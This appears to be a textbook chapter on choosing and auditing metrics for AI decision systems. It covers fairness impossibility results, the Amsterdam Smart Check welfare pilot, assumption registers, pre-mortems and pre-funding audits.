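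Settling the facts first makes sense because a clash of priorities sometimes disappears once people know them. If each unsolved problem costs the company £20 in lost business, the new version loses £9,000 a week to save £6,000, and the finance department should oppose it too. People also make the opposite mistake and commission study after study on a question that no study can answer. One way to tell whether a dispute is about facts or priorities is to ask each side what result would change its mind.

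Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) draw a similar distinction in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They call it normative *uncertainty* when there is an answer about what people want that the system could in principle learn, and normative *indeterminacy* when no standard or consensus exists yet. They also borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not equal either. They object that AI researchers tend to treat all of this as uncertainty, as though people's values were already there for a system to discover. They think developers should treat dissent as evidence that the specification may need to change.

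### A conflict that no measurement removes

The office and the claimant from the start of this section cannot both get everything they want if the model covers two groups with different rates of error. Suppose a model flags benefit applications that may contain a serious error. For any one group of applicants, let

- $p$ be the *base rate*, the share of applications that do contain a serious error;
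- $PPV$ be the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged applications that do;
- $FNR$ be the *false negative rate*, the share of applications with a serious error that the model fails to flag;
- $FPR$ be the *false positive rate*, the share of sound applications that the model flags anyway.

In a group of $N$ people, the model correctly flags $pN(1-FNR)$ applications. For every correct flag there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ sound applications gives

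$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

Now suppose that the model works equally well in both groups from the office's point of view, with a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3. The last two factors multiply to 0.3, and the base rates do the rest:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a serious error | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
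| Sound | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

An honest applicant in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as an honest applicant in group B. With these values, this must be true under the formula. Forcing the error rates to match makes flags more reliable in one group than the other. If both groups had false positive and false negative rates of 30%, a flag would be right 70% of the time in group A and only 37% in group B.

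Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for US defendants. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the disputed Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were later recorded as reoffending, and with base rates that far apart, a score cannot be equal across groups in both ways. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, point out that researchers studying school and employment tests had proved similar results in the 1960s and 1970s.

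A developer can equalise the error rates by treating the groups differently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* works through a case with base rates of 50% and 30%.<br>

In this 2026 textbook example, a single threshold for everyone gives false positive rates of 26.7% for the first group and 9.3% for the second. Lowering the second group's threshold raises its rate to 26.9%, about the same as the first group's. But the office then investigates people in the second group at risk scores too low to trigger an investigation in the first, and by the formula only about 54% of its flags in the second group are correct, compared with 73% in the first.

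This matters more when the base rates are further apart. When PPV and FNR are equal, the false positive rates differ by the ratio of the two values of $p/(1-p)$. That ratio is 4 for base rates of 50% and 20%, but only 1.13 for 22% and 20%. The theorem rules out exact equality, but near equality is often acceptable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets that found many models meeting the supposedly incompatible criteria when the metrics only had to be nearly equal.

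Another reply is that the false positive rate is the wrong thing to equalise. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that a higher rate in one group does not show that its members face a higher risk of error, and gives a case in which a person should prefer to belong to a group with a rate of 40% over one with 15%. On this view, a model is unfair if its scores mean different things for different groups or if the groups face different thresholds. Chouldechova's analysis of penalties explains why others still care about the rate. If a flag delays a payment by four weeks, honest applicants wait 1.2 weeks on average in group A and 0.3 in group B. Choosing between these views means deciding which matters more for this decision, the model's treatment of evidence about a person or the burden on people who did nothing wrong.

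When the record consists of arrests or past investigations, the base rate may itself be wrong, and better data can correct it. Changing the policy can also help. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) observes that the usual impossibility result assumes people's behaviour is fixed, and argues that adjusting the stakes of being classified can remove the incompatibility. The office could, for instance, keep paying people while it investigates them, which would reduce the harm of a false positive without changing the false positive rates.

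### Ways to settle a conflict

If the groups still disagree once the facts are established, someone has to choose a procedure for settling the disagreement. The new version of the assistant is a convenient test case because different procedures lead to different conclusions about it.

A weighted sum puts everything on one scale. If the company values a solved problem at £10, the new version comes out ahead, since it saves £6,000 and loses £4,500 worth of solutions. At £15 it comes out behind. The method is consistent and makes the exchange rate explicit, but the result is a single score, and few people who see it will ask where the £10 came from. A sum also counts 450 lost solutions the same whether they are spread across all customers or fall mostly on those who write in Polish. The card toolkit of Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues originally had sliders for rating a design on each value from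 one to seven. The researchers removed them after 21 of the 30 designers who reviewed the toolkit questioned the numbers. One designer asked what separates a 5 from a 6 on trust.

A minimum threshold limits how much a gain for one group can make up for a loss to another. If the company requires that at least 80% of all problems get solved, the current version passes with 84% and the new one fails with 79.5%. The new version would have passed a 79% requirement, so the argument becomes one about where to set the threshold, and people tend to forget that somebody chose it. There is also no penalty for losses that stay above the threshold. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate is treated as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 50% of one group's applicants and 40% of another's just passes.

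A veto goes further and lets one group stop the project. It suits cases where a small group could suffer serious harm that a majority would barely notice. But it protects the status quo, including its faults, and gives great power to whoever decides which groups get a veto.

Reporting separate metrics side by side keeps the conflict between them visible. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies reporting a single fairness metric can obscure the trade-off practitioners most need to see, and it reports several for each case. But reporting several metrics doesn't settle which should take priority, and a manager can quietly act on the one they prefer. The list also can't be complete. Smola and Smola prove that when two groups' data differ at all, even if their base rates are equal, a model can satisfy any finite checklist of fairness criteria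 and still violate another criterion. They also show that satisfying more well-chosen criteria reduces the worst violation that can remain.

A vote produces a decision and gives it some legitimacy, but the result depends on who gets a vote. Customers and staff would probably outvote the finance department if each group had one vote, whereas customers would have no vote if only departments did. Voting also ignores how much each person stands to lose and limits the choice to the options on the ballot.

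Not building the system doesn't avoid the choice, because people will still make the decisions, and their current method also has error rates, which often nobody has measured.

*AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for UK civil servants, contrasts two ways of weighing values that help in choosing among these procedures. In the first, which is based on consequences, a loss is acceptable if the overall result is better, as in a weighted sum. In the second, which is based on principles, certain trades are ruled out whatever the benefit, as with thresholds and vetoes. A sensible combination is to set thresholds for the few things that no group should have to give up, report the remaining metrics side by side, and have a named person choose and explain why. The choice still requires judgment, but it is clear who made it and what was given up.

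### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to handle such a conflict well. In 2019, its welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select benefit applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those investigated, and avoid bias. The main accounts are *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), the text of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, and a technical companion, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports).

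The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Its first version looked biased against different groups depending on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
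| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but among applicants who did not warrant investigation, those who were not Dutch were more likely to be flagged. These figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others were labelled as worth investigating. The labels depended on the judgment of city staff, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so part of the difference in base rates may reflect bias.

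The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that wrongful investigations do harm, so groups should bear them equally, and that the false discovery rate mostly concerns efficiency. The choice is defensible, and the city explained it, which many projects don't do. But the false positive share also made the disparity look smaller than the false positive rate did. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged by the first measure and 1.7 times as likely by the second. The figures differ because the false positive share divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did contain errors.

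The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates, objected to the experiment itself. City staff presented the plan to it in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which made the algorithm disproportionate. The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have backed the project and said there was "too much emotion" in the group.

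To correct the bias, the city reweighted the cases in the training data. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of false positives, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing the model for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

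In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model was meant to flag fewer people than before, but it flagged more, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, since more than half the training cases were labelled worth investigating while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have fixed the reversed bias, which nobody has fully explained.

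In November 2023, the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with the biases that process has. He has a point, but the pilot gave no good reason to prefer the model, which had failed by the city's own measures of accuracy and fairness.

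### Whether participation comes too late

The council could change the list of variables but not the decision to predict who deserved investigation. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, think this is typical. They argue that an audit can certify an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen its objective, and they cite the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of need. They propose a "power test" to examine who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They want affected people to have a say over objectives before deployment, whereas the EU's AI Act encourages their participation only "where appropriate".

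Existing guidance already prompts teams to consider whether to use AI and what to target, but a question in a voluntary workbook gives nobody the power to change the answer. Ragnedda and Ruiu themselves note that the US standards institute, NIST, asks organisations to make a go-or-no-go decision, and that UNESCO's assessment covers whether using AI is justified at all. The UK workbook's design-phase assessment starts with whether AI is the right solution, and then whether the target variable is a "fair, reasonable, and widely acceptable definition" of the outcome. But it too calls for consulting stakeholders about the target only "where appropriate", and Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that dominant interests often steer such discussions.

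De Koning replied that some groups will never agree. That may be true, but it does not make their objection irrational. The Participation Council disputed the priority the city gave to finding errors, and bias testing could not have settled that dispute. Elected politicians might have been the right people to settle it, but city council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, describes the Participation Council's contribution to the algorithm's design and use as "valuable input". The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Its decision cites an evaluation that found the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

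Toolkits for early deliberation are meant to help people raise objections while the design can still change. The toolkit by Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues has a library of AI capabilities, 24 cards that pair values with possible harms, and a map on which designers place an idea between two competing values. In one exercise, a designer had planned a personalised news feed for each resident of a neighbourhood. Using the map led the designer to wonder whether people with different feeds would still be living together, and the designer added a shared feed that everyone would see.

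The researchers tested the toolkit in two stages. First, thirty designers watched videos of it. On average, they rated its usefulness 6.5 out of 7 but their likelihood of adopting it 5.6, mainly because using it meant leaving their usual software. After a redesign, 12 designers used it on an invented project. Those who saw the harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.3 substantial changes to their ideas, compared with 1.8 for those who saw them later. This fits the view that timing matters, but the designers chose their own order, and the more reflective ones may have picked those cards sooner. The study did not include designers working without the toolkit, and nobody built the products. Because all the participants were designers, the study cannot show whether the cards bring out what affected people would say themselves.

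The evidence for early participation is therefore thin, and the Amsterdam case is better evidence that late participation has limits. People can influence what is still undecided when they join. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. That project would have needed a different target variable and different data, so it needed to be proposed in 2019.

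## Writing down the assumptions before building

Suppose the support company replaces its count of closed conversations with a better metric, the number of conversations that the assistant closes and the customer does not follow up on within seven days. The change takes little work because the log already records when customers write again. But the new metric depends on several assumptions about customers and the log, any of which could be false.

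An *assumption register* is a dated list of such beliefs. Each entry gives the claim that links the metric to the goal, the reason to believe it, the observation that would refute it, a threshold, an owner and the date of the test. The owner should be a named person, though job titles will do for an invented company. Here are four entries it could write before building anything:

| Claim | Reason to believe it | What would refute it | Threshold | Owner | Test date |
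|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who do not return within seven days had their problem solved | People with an unsolved problem usually write again | Phone calls to 200 of them find many who gave up | At least 90% solved | Head of customer research | 1 February |
| Customers who do return still have the same problem | Few people have two problems in one week | 200 return conversations include many new questions | At least 80% the same problem | Support team leader | 1 February |
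| The log recognises a customer who returns | Customers sign in before they write | People who follow up by phone appear as new customers | At least 95% of 300 follow-ups matched | Data engineer | 15 January |
| Staying away means as much with the new version as with the current one | Both versions use the same help pages | Phone calls during a trial find more people giving up | Share solved falls by at most 4 points | Head of customer research | End of trial |

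The third column is usually the hardest to fill in. "Customers like the assistant" can't go into the register until somebody says what they would expect to see if it were false. An unresolved disagreement about priorities doesn't belong in the register, because no observation would refute either side.

The claims need separate tests because their errors can cancel out. Suppose the assistant closes conversations with 6,000 customers. Of these, 5,000 don't return, and 4,500 of those had their problem solved. Of the 1,000 who return, 300 had their first problem solved and have a new question. The metric is then 5,000, which looks close to the true number of solved problems, 4,800. But the metric has misclassified 800 customers, and if the next version makes more people give up, the errors will stop cancelling out.

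A threshold should come from the decision that the metric informs. Suppose the new version raises the metric from $M_1 = 5{,}000$ to $M_2 = 5{,}250$, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of those customers whose problem was solved. Leaving aside customers who return, the new version solves more problems only if

$$q_2 > q_1 \cdot \frac{M_1}{M_2} = 0.90 \times \frac{5{,}000}{5{,}250} \approx 0.857$$

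A fall of slightly more than four points would turn the apparent improvement into a loss, which is where the threshold in the last row comes from. Testing that entry is expensive. With 200 phone calls per version, the measured difference would be uncertain by about six points either way, and reducing that to two points would take about 1,700 calls per version. If the company can't afford them, it is better to find out before using the metric to compare versions.

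### Questions that bring assumptions out

People tend not to notice their own assumptions, so a list of questions helps. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) derive such a list from validity theory. They illustrate it with invented answers for a US child welfare hotline, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate.

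The team first describes the decision, then considers what it would ask an oracle that knew the future. For the hotline, the question is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. This reverses the Oracle Test, which starts from the recorded quantity. Next, the team lists the outcomes in its records and writes down how each differs from the oracle's answer, for which people the gap is largest, and when the outcome becomes known. One candidate is another call about the same child. The agency observes this for every report, but people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour again, even when the true risk is the same. Another candidate is removal from home, which the agency observes only for the cases it investigates.

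The same part of the protocol covers convergent, discriminant and predictive validity. Coston and colleagues cite a study of a screening tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict removal from home. The study found that children with high scores were also at higher risk of going to hospital with an injury, and it presents this as evidence that removal is a reasonable proxy for harm. In a register, that finding would go under "reasons to believe". It supports a link with physical injury better than one with neglect, which may never put a child in hospital.

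The team also gives evidence that each input plausibly raises or lowers the risk of the oracle outcome, since a correlation alone could be due to chance. It then compares the people in the training data with those the model will meet. In the invented example, the data cover 2015 to 2020, but from mid-2019 the law required teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse, so later calls differ from most of the training data. Such gaps can hide unfairness. Coston and colleagues mention a lending study in which disparities were noticeably smaller among approved applicants than among everyone who applied. Finally, the team states exactly what benefit it expects and weighs that against the problems it has found.

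The paper's protocol uses open questions because a yes-or-no checklist discourages discussion. A checklist that asks whether the team has done everything necessary before release also takes release for granted. The paper calls the protocol a skeleton and says that it can't, on its own, justify using a model.

A data team can't answer all of these questions alone. In *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody can judge whether a model captures the right kind of risk without knowing how the law defines risk and what rules the staff follow. For example, child welfare workers screen calls for immediate danger, while the usual models predict whether a child will later be placed outside the home.

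Between November 2022 and June 2023, the same group worked with 32 agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and community advocates to design a procedure for such conversations. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, which has 132 questions for public agencies deciding whether to build an AI tool at all. Of these, 52 concern goals and intended use, including a set headed "Assumptions behind outcome choice". A facilitator picks the topics and participants, the group discusses a selection of questions, and the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main counter-arguments and any follow-up tasks. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments. The counter-arguments and tasks would fit easily into a register, but the template doesn't include thresholds.

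The participants described failures that earlier questions might have prevented. One developer's managers had asked for a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any. The managers saw it as "this cool thing we could do", but it would have produced more referrals than the agency could investigate. An agency leader recalled saying that the community was informing the agency's work, then realising that the people consulted were not necessarily the ones its decisions affected. The paper also cites MiDAS, a fraud detection system that Michigan's unemployment agency used for more than two years before discovering that it had been wrong in over 90% of its cases. A test scheduled for the first months could have exposed the errors much sooner.

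These accounts are good evidence that agencies skip such questions, but they can't show that the guidebook helps. The participants designed and reviewed it, and pilots were only planned when the paper came out. The project's web page, *Situate AI Guidebook*, labels version 1 a work in progress.

### Imagining that the project failed

A general list of questions will miss risks specific to a project. One way to find them is a *pre-mortem*, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which people imagine before a project starts that it has already failed, and explain why. For a metric, the facilitator can ask people to imagine that, a year from now, the number has gone up every month but customers are worse off, and to explain what happened.

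A support agent might write that the assistant kept telling customers to allow ten working days for a refund, so the customers didn't complain until the third week. A salesperson might write that customers stopped coming back because they had moved to a competitor. Each story reveals an assumption missing from the list. The first is that a failed solution becomes apparent within seven days, and the second is that customers who stay away are still customers.

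People should write their answers alone before anyone speaks. A frontline worker told Kawakami and colleagues that raising a concern in front of other staff could be "a bit daunting", and suggested that colleagues first meet separately and write their concerns down. A question from the guidebook also works well alongside a pre-mortem: if the tool did a perfect job of improving its target outcome, what problems would that create elsewhere? For the assistant, one answer is that staff would be left with only difficult conversations all day.

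### What Australia asks of its agencies

Statement 12 of Australia's government standard for AI requires agencies to identify, assess and select metrics appropriate to the system. This includes analysing the limitations of each metric, choosing several that complement one another, and having a method for testing assumptions and finding missing information. Agencies must also assess and document trade-offs, such as whether a false positive would do more harm than a false negative.

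Agencies should reconsider their metrics as the project progresses and keep checking that the metrics are correct. Before relying on a metric, they should check that it correctly reflects errors, failures and successes, and that it is accurate when the system lacks information.

That last check would matter a lot to the support company. If the log misses a returning customer, the metric counts the first conversation as solved, so poor records make the assistant look better. Making this check optional is odd, because even a carefully chosen metric is little use if it counts failures as successes. *Statement 12* also sets no deadline for testing assumptions and does not require a threshold or an owner. An agency could follow it whether it tested its assumptions before launch or years later.

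### Setting the threshold before seeing the result

Suppose the phone calls find that 172 of 200 customers (86%) had their problem solved, but the register required 90%. Somebody will say that 85% was always a more realistic threshold. Somebody else will find that nine of the 28 customers who said no had misunderstood the question, which would raise the figure to 90.5%. Both points may be true, but nobody would have looked for them if the first result had been 91%.

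Repeating a test until it passes is just as misleading. If the true share is 86%, a survey of 200 customers has about a 6% chance of reaching 90%. A team that runs the survey in five separate weeks and reports the best result has roughly a one in four chance. The entry should therefore specify the sample, the wording of the question and the number of attempts, along with the threshold.

San Francisco's *SF AI Playbook* advises setting up an evaluation plan before starting a pilot. Amsterdam benefited from stating its aims in advance. The city had said that Smart Check should lead to fewer investigations, so it could hardly call the pilot a success when the model flagged more people than before.

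A team that fixes a threshold early may set it badly, because it knows least at that point. If it does, it should change the threshold in a way that others can check. For example, if the company tests the claim about failed solutions and learns that refunds do take ten working days, it makes sense to extend the window from seven days to 21. The owner leaves the old entry in place and adds a new one recording the date, the reason, who approved the change, and whether anyone had already seen results. If someone had, the company reports the result under both rules and tests the new rule on fresh data.

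A useful check is whether the reason for a change would still have justified it if the result had gone the other way. The refund delay passes because seven days is too short whatever the survey found. Lowering the threshold to 85% because the result was 86% does not pass, since that reason depends on the result.

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that teams also record why they did not make certain decisions, and list the nuance they may lose when they turn a goal into a machine learning task. For the support company, that list might include how many times a customer had to explain the problem before getting a solution.

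### Whether such records change decisions

A register takes up staff time, and most of the evidence on similar records is discouraging. Many studies concern model cards, which developers publish alongside a model to describe its uses, performance and limits. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them, had a card, with a median length of about 238 words. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards from the site and found that only 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% contained risk text copied from a set of 2,672 cards.

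Cards for popular models are better. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 of them closely and found that 12 explicitly covered intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. This doesn't show that careful documentation makes a model popular, since well-funded teams may be better at both documenting models and making popular ones. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) analysed ten cards along with 26 guidelines on AI and ethics, and found that developers mostly wrote about capabilities and reliability, and overlooked matters such as fairness and user autonomy. The performance figures may also be unreliable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got.

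Even records written for a specific buyer can lack the detail that buyer needs. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has a form with 23 open questions for companies that want to sell them AI systems, and more than 300 public bodies use it. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, interviewed 19 vendors and officials and analysed 39 completed forms. Officials often wanted the form to help them assess risk, while vendors often saw it as marketing or a low-risk obligation. The answers often lacked enough detail on design and evaluation. The forms were still useful for starting a conversation, and the researchers recommend following them with direct questions, tests or outside evaluation.

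The best evidence that a record can affect a decision comes from two experiments by Rao and colleagues. They built a program that drafts a risk report for a model from other models' cards and records of past AI incidents. In the first experiment, 50 developers wrote to an imaginary manager asking to use a model in hiring, and 74% preferred the new report to the risk sections of an ordinary card. In the second, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for a media task. With the new report, they gave better arguments for their choice and decided more cautiously. But the tasks were invented and nothing was at stake, and both experiments compared a good record with a poor one. None of these studies compared real projects that kept such a record with projects that did not.

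The findings suggest ways to keep a register from becoming mere paperwork. Copied text is easy to spot when every entry has to cite an observation from the project's own data. Interviews may also bring out more than a form. *Impact Matters!* (2026) describes an audit method with at least four interviews, split between an organisational lead and a technical lead, about how the project is supposed to achieve its purpose. Somebody outside the project also has to read the answers critically, whereas the GovAI Coalition's own reviews mainly check that forms are complete. Missing a test date should have a consequence. The support company could treat any entry without a result by its date as failed and hold back the release until the owner has run the test.

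## Auditing the metric before the project is funded

The support company holds back a release until it has test results for its assumptions, but by then it has already paid to build the assistant. A manager who has just spent £400,000 on a new assistant will be inclined to accept a weak metric. In a *pre-funding audit*, people outside the project review the goal, the metric and the assumptions before anyone commits the money.

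Before a project is funded, a team can drop a metric by rewriting a page of the proposal. Later, it may have to relabel data and retrain a model, or scrap the project. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a large firm's tool for tagging business documents. The firm had not adequately consulted the people who would use it, and one of its designers said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The tool did badly in testing and never went into use.

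An early audit has less evidence to draw on, because the model doesn't exist yet and nobody knows how people will respond to it. But most organisations have records of how they do the job now, and an auditor can learn a lot from those.

### What existing records can show

The auditor starts with the written goal, the list of rival measures and the assumption register, and then tests what they can on old data. For the support company, the work divides roughly like this:

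| Question | Before funding | Only after building |
|---|---|---|
| Does the metric fit the goal? | Apply it to awkward past conversations | Apply it to new kinds of conversation |
| Would a rival measure lead to a different choice? | Compute both on last year's log | Compute both for the new version |
| Does the log record events correctly? | Trace a few hundred past cases by hand | Repeat after any change to the software |
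| Does a higher score mean more solved problems? | Compare earlier versions of the assistant | Run a trial |
| Can a model raise the score by cheating? | Ask staff how they would cheat | Train a model on the metric and look |

Old records can reveal serious faults in a metric. Obermeyer and colleagues compared cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels using data that the hospital already held. An auditor could have made the same comparison before the hospital adopted a product that predicted cost.

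### The auditor's job

Whoever decides whether to fund the project should appoint the auditor and pay the same fee whatever the verdict. In the support company that would normally be the finance director, but the finance department benefits from a metric that favours closing conversations cheaply, so the chief executive is a better choice. The auditor also shouldn't be able to earn money from building the project or from running a study they recommend.

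The NSW Department of Customer Service's *Digital Assurance Framework* (2024), which covers digital projects in New South Wales, Australia, defines a reviewer as independent if neither the agency delivering the project nor its project team influences or controls them. Reviewers should also pass a conflict-of-interest test. For some lower-risk projects, the executive responsible for the project commissions the review. The reviewers must still come from outside the agency, but the person choosing them wants the project to go ahead.

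The audit requires an understanding of both measurement and the work that the system will do, so it often takes two people. A statistician may not know that refunds take ten working days, and a support manager may not notice that a sample is too small.

The audit should end in one of four verdicts:

- *Fund.* Existing records support the metric for its stated use, and the remaining tests can wait.
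- *Fund a validation study first.* The goal is clear, but the metric depends on a doubtful assumption that a cheap test could refute.
- *Revise.* The goal is vague, or the same records contain a better measure.
- *Refuse.* No available measure comes close enough to the goal, or the people responsible have not settled a serious dispute about the goal itself.

When the team won't let the auditor see the records, Kim and colleagues have a separate grade, "inadequate access", which is better than guessing. A favourable verdict approves only spending, and launch is approved later in a separate decision.

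### A verdict on the support assistant

Suppose the support company's team asks for £400,000 to build a new version of the assistant. It plans to train and judge this version on the number of conversations closed without a follow-up within seven days. The auditor might write:

> I recommend releasing £20,000 now for a validation study before funding the build. The goal is clear, and this metric is better than a count of closed conversations, but the team has little evidence that customers who stay away had their problems solved. If many of them gave up, training would reward the assistant for driving customers away. The head of customer research will phone 600 of these customers, drawn at random from last month's log, and two people from outside the project will judge whether each problem was solved. The 200 calls planned in the register would leave an uncertainty of about four points either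 way, and 600 would reduce it to about two and a half. For customers who don't answer, the two judges should use the transcripts and report the results separately, because people who gave up may be less willing to talk. If at least 90% had their problem solved, I recommend releasing £130,000 for a prototype and a small trial. The remaining £250,000 depends on whether staying away means the same thing with the new version. If the share is below 90%, the team must propose another metric before it gets any money for the build.

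Releasing money in steps like this is called *staged funding*. A little arithmetic shows when the first step is worth paying for. Let $q$ be the chance that the metric is bad, $C$ the cost of the build and $S$ the cost of the study. Assume that the study catches every bad metric and that a system built on a bad metric is worth nothing. The study always costs $S$, and with probability $q$ it saves $C$, so it pays for itself on average if

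$$q > \frac{S}{C} = \frac{20{,}000}{400{,}000} = 5\%$$

*Evaluating and prioritising artificial intelligence projects* (Hajkowicz, 2025), a guide from the Australian science agency CSIRO, cites estimates that at least 80% of AI projects fail. These estimates are rough, but if bad metrics caused even one failure in ten, $q$ would be 8%. Hajkowicz blames many failures on choosing the wrong projects, and recommends considering the value of being able to change course as new information arrives. The guide's checklist includes whether performance metrics can measure a project's expected benefits, but it doesn't require evidence that the chosen metrics do.

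### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University withholds some AI research grants until the applicants have completed an ethics review. The review covers risks to society rather than metrics, so it is only indirect evidence of how a metric audit would work, but it does show what happens when researchers must respond to an outside panel before they receive funding.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) is an account of the review's first year by the people who created it. Applicants to the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) attached a statement to their proposals. In the first part, they described the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they gave principles for reducing those risks and explained how their design would follow them.

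HAI judged the proposals on merit and sent the ones it wanted to fund to an interdisciplinary panel of Stanford faculty. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knew the field and one from a complementary discipline. They wrote comments and privately scored their level of concern, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying cases. It cleared some proposals immediately and asked other teams to respond, sometimes more than once. HAI released the money after this process. The panel could recommend against a grant, but HAI made the final decision.

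The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller "seed" projects to respond, and it eventually supported every project. For 26 of the seed projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, and the journal version, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. Bernstein and colleagues also interviewed 16 researchers. Four could name a specific change they had made, and one of these had refocused the project's main research question on privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Another said the panel's comments concerned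 data the project had already collected, so it was too late to change anything.

Researchers on one of the large projects wanted to build AI tutors and optimise them for long-term engagement. The panel questioned this target because an algorithm could do well on it by concentrating on the students most likely to stay and neglecting those most likely to drop out, who were often poorer. The panel accepted the team's reply that answering the question was one of the goals of the research, along with its promise to work with experts in educational equity.

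The panel found a real fault in the target before the project was funded, as a metric audit should. But it accepted a promise when it should have asked for a test. For example, the team could have used records from an existing course to see which students such a target would favour.

The review is still in use. *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws on its organizers' five years of experience to argue that the US National Science Foundation should promote similar reflection in its own grantmaking. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call, which closed in August 2026, offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. Applicants had to include a one-page statement, and the panel's recommendations were one of the selection criteria. So the review is practical and tolerable enough to last, but that doesn't show that it improves projects.

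### Government reviews

New South Wales reviews projects at decision points called gates, where independent experts look for problems that could stop a project from succeeding. A project clears a gate once the agency has met the critical recommendations and has a plan for the others. In 2024, the state made AI risk part of this process for digital projects over A$5 million, and potentially for smaller, high-risk ones. An official quoted in Digital NSW's *What's new in the Digital Assurance Framework and AI Assessment Framework* said this would let the government consider whether AI was suitable "before we start to build and invest".

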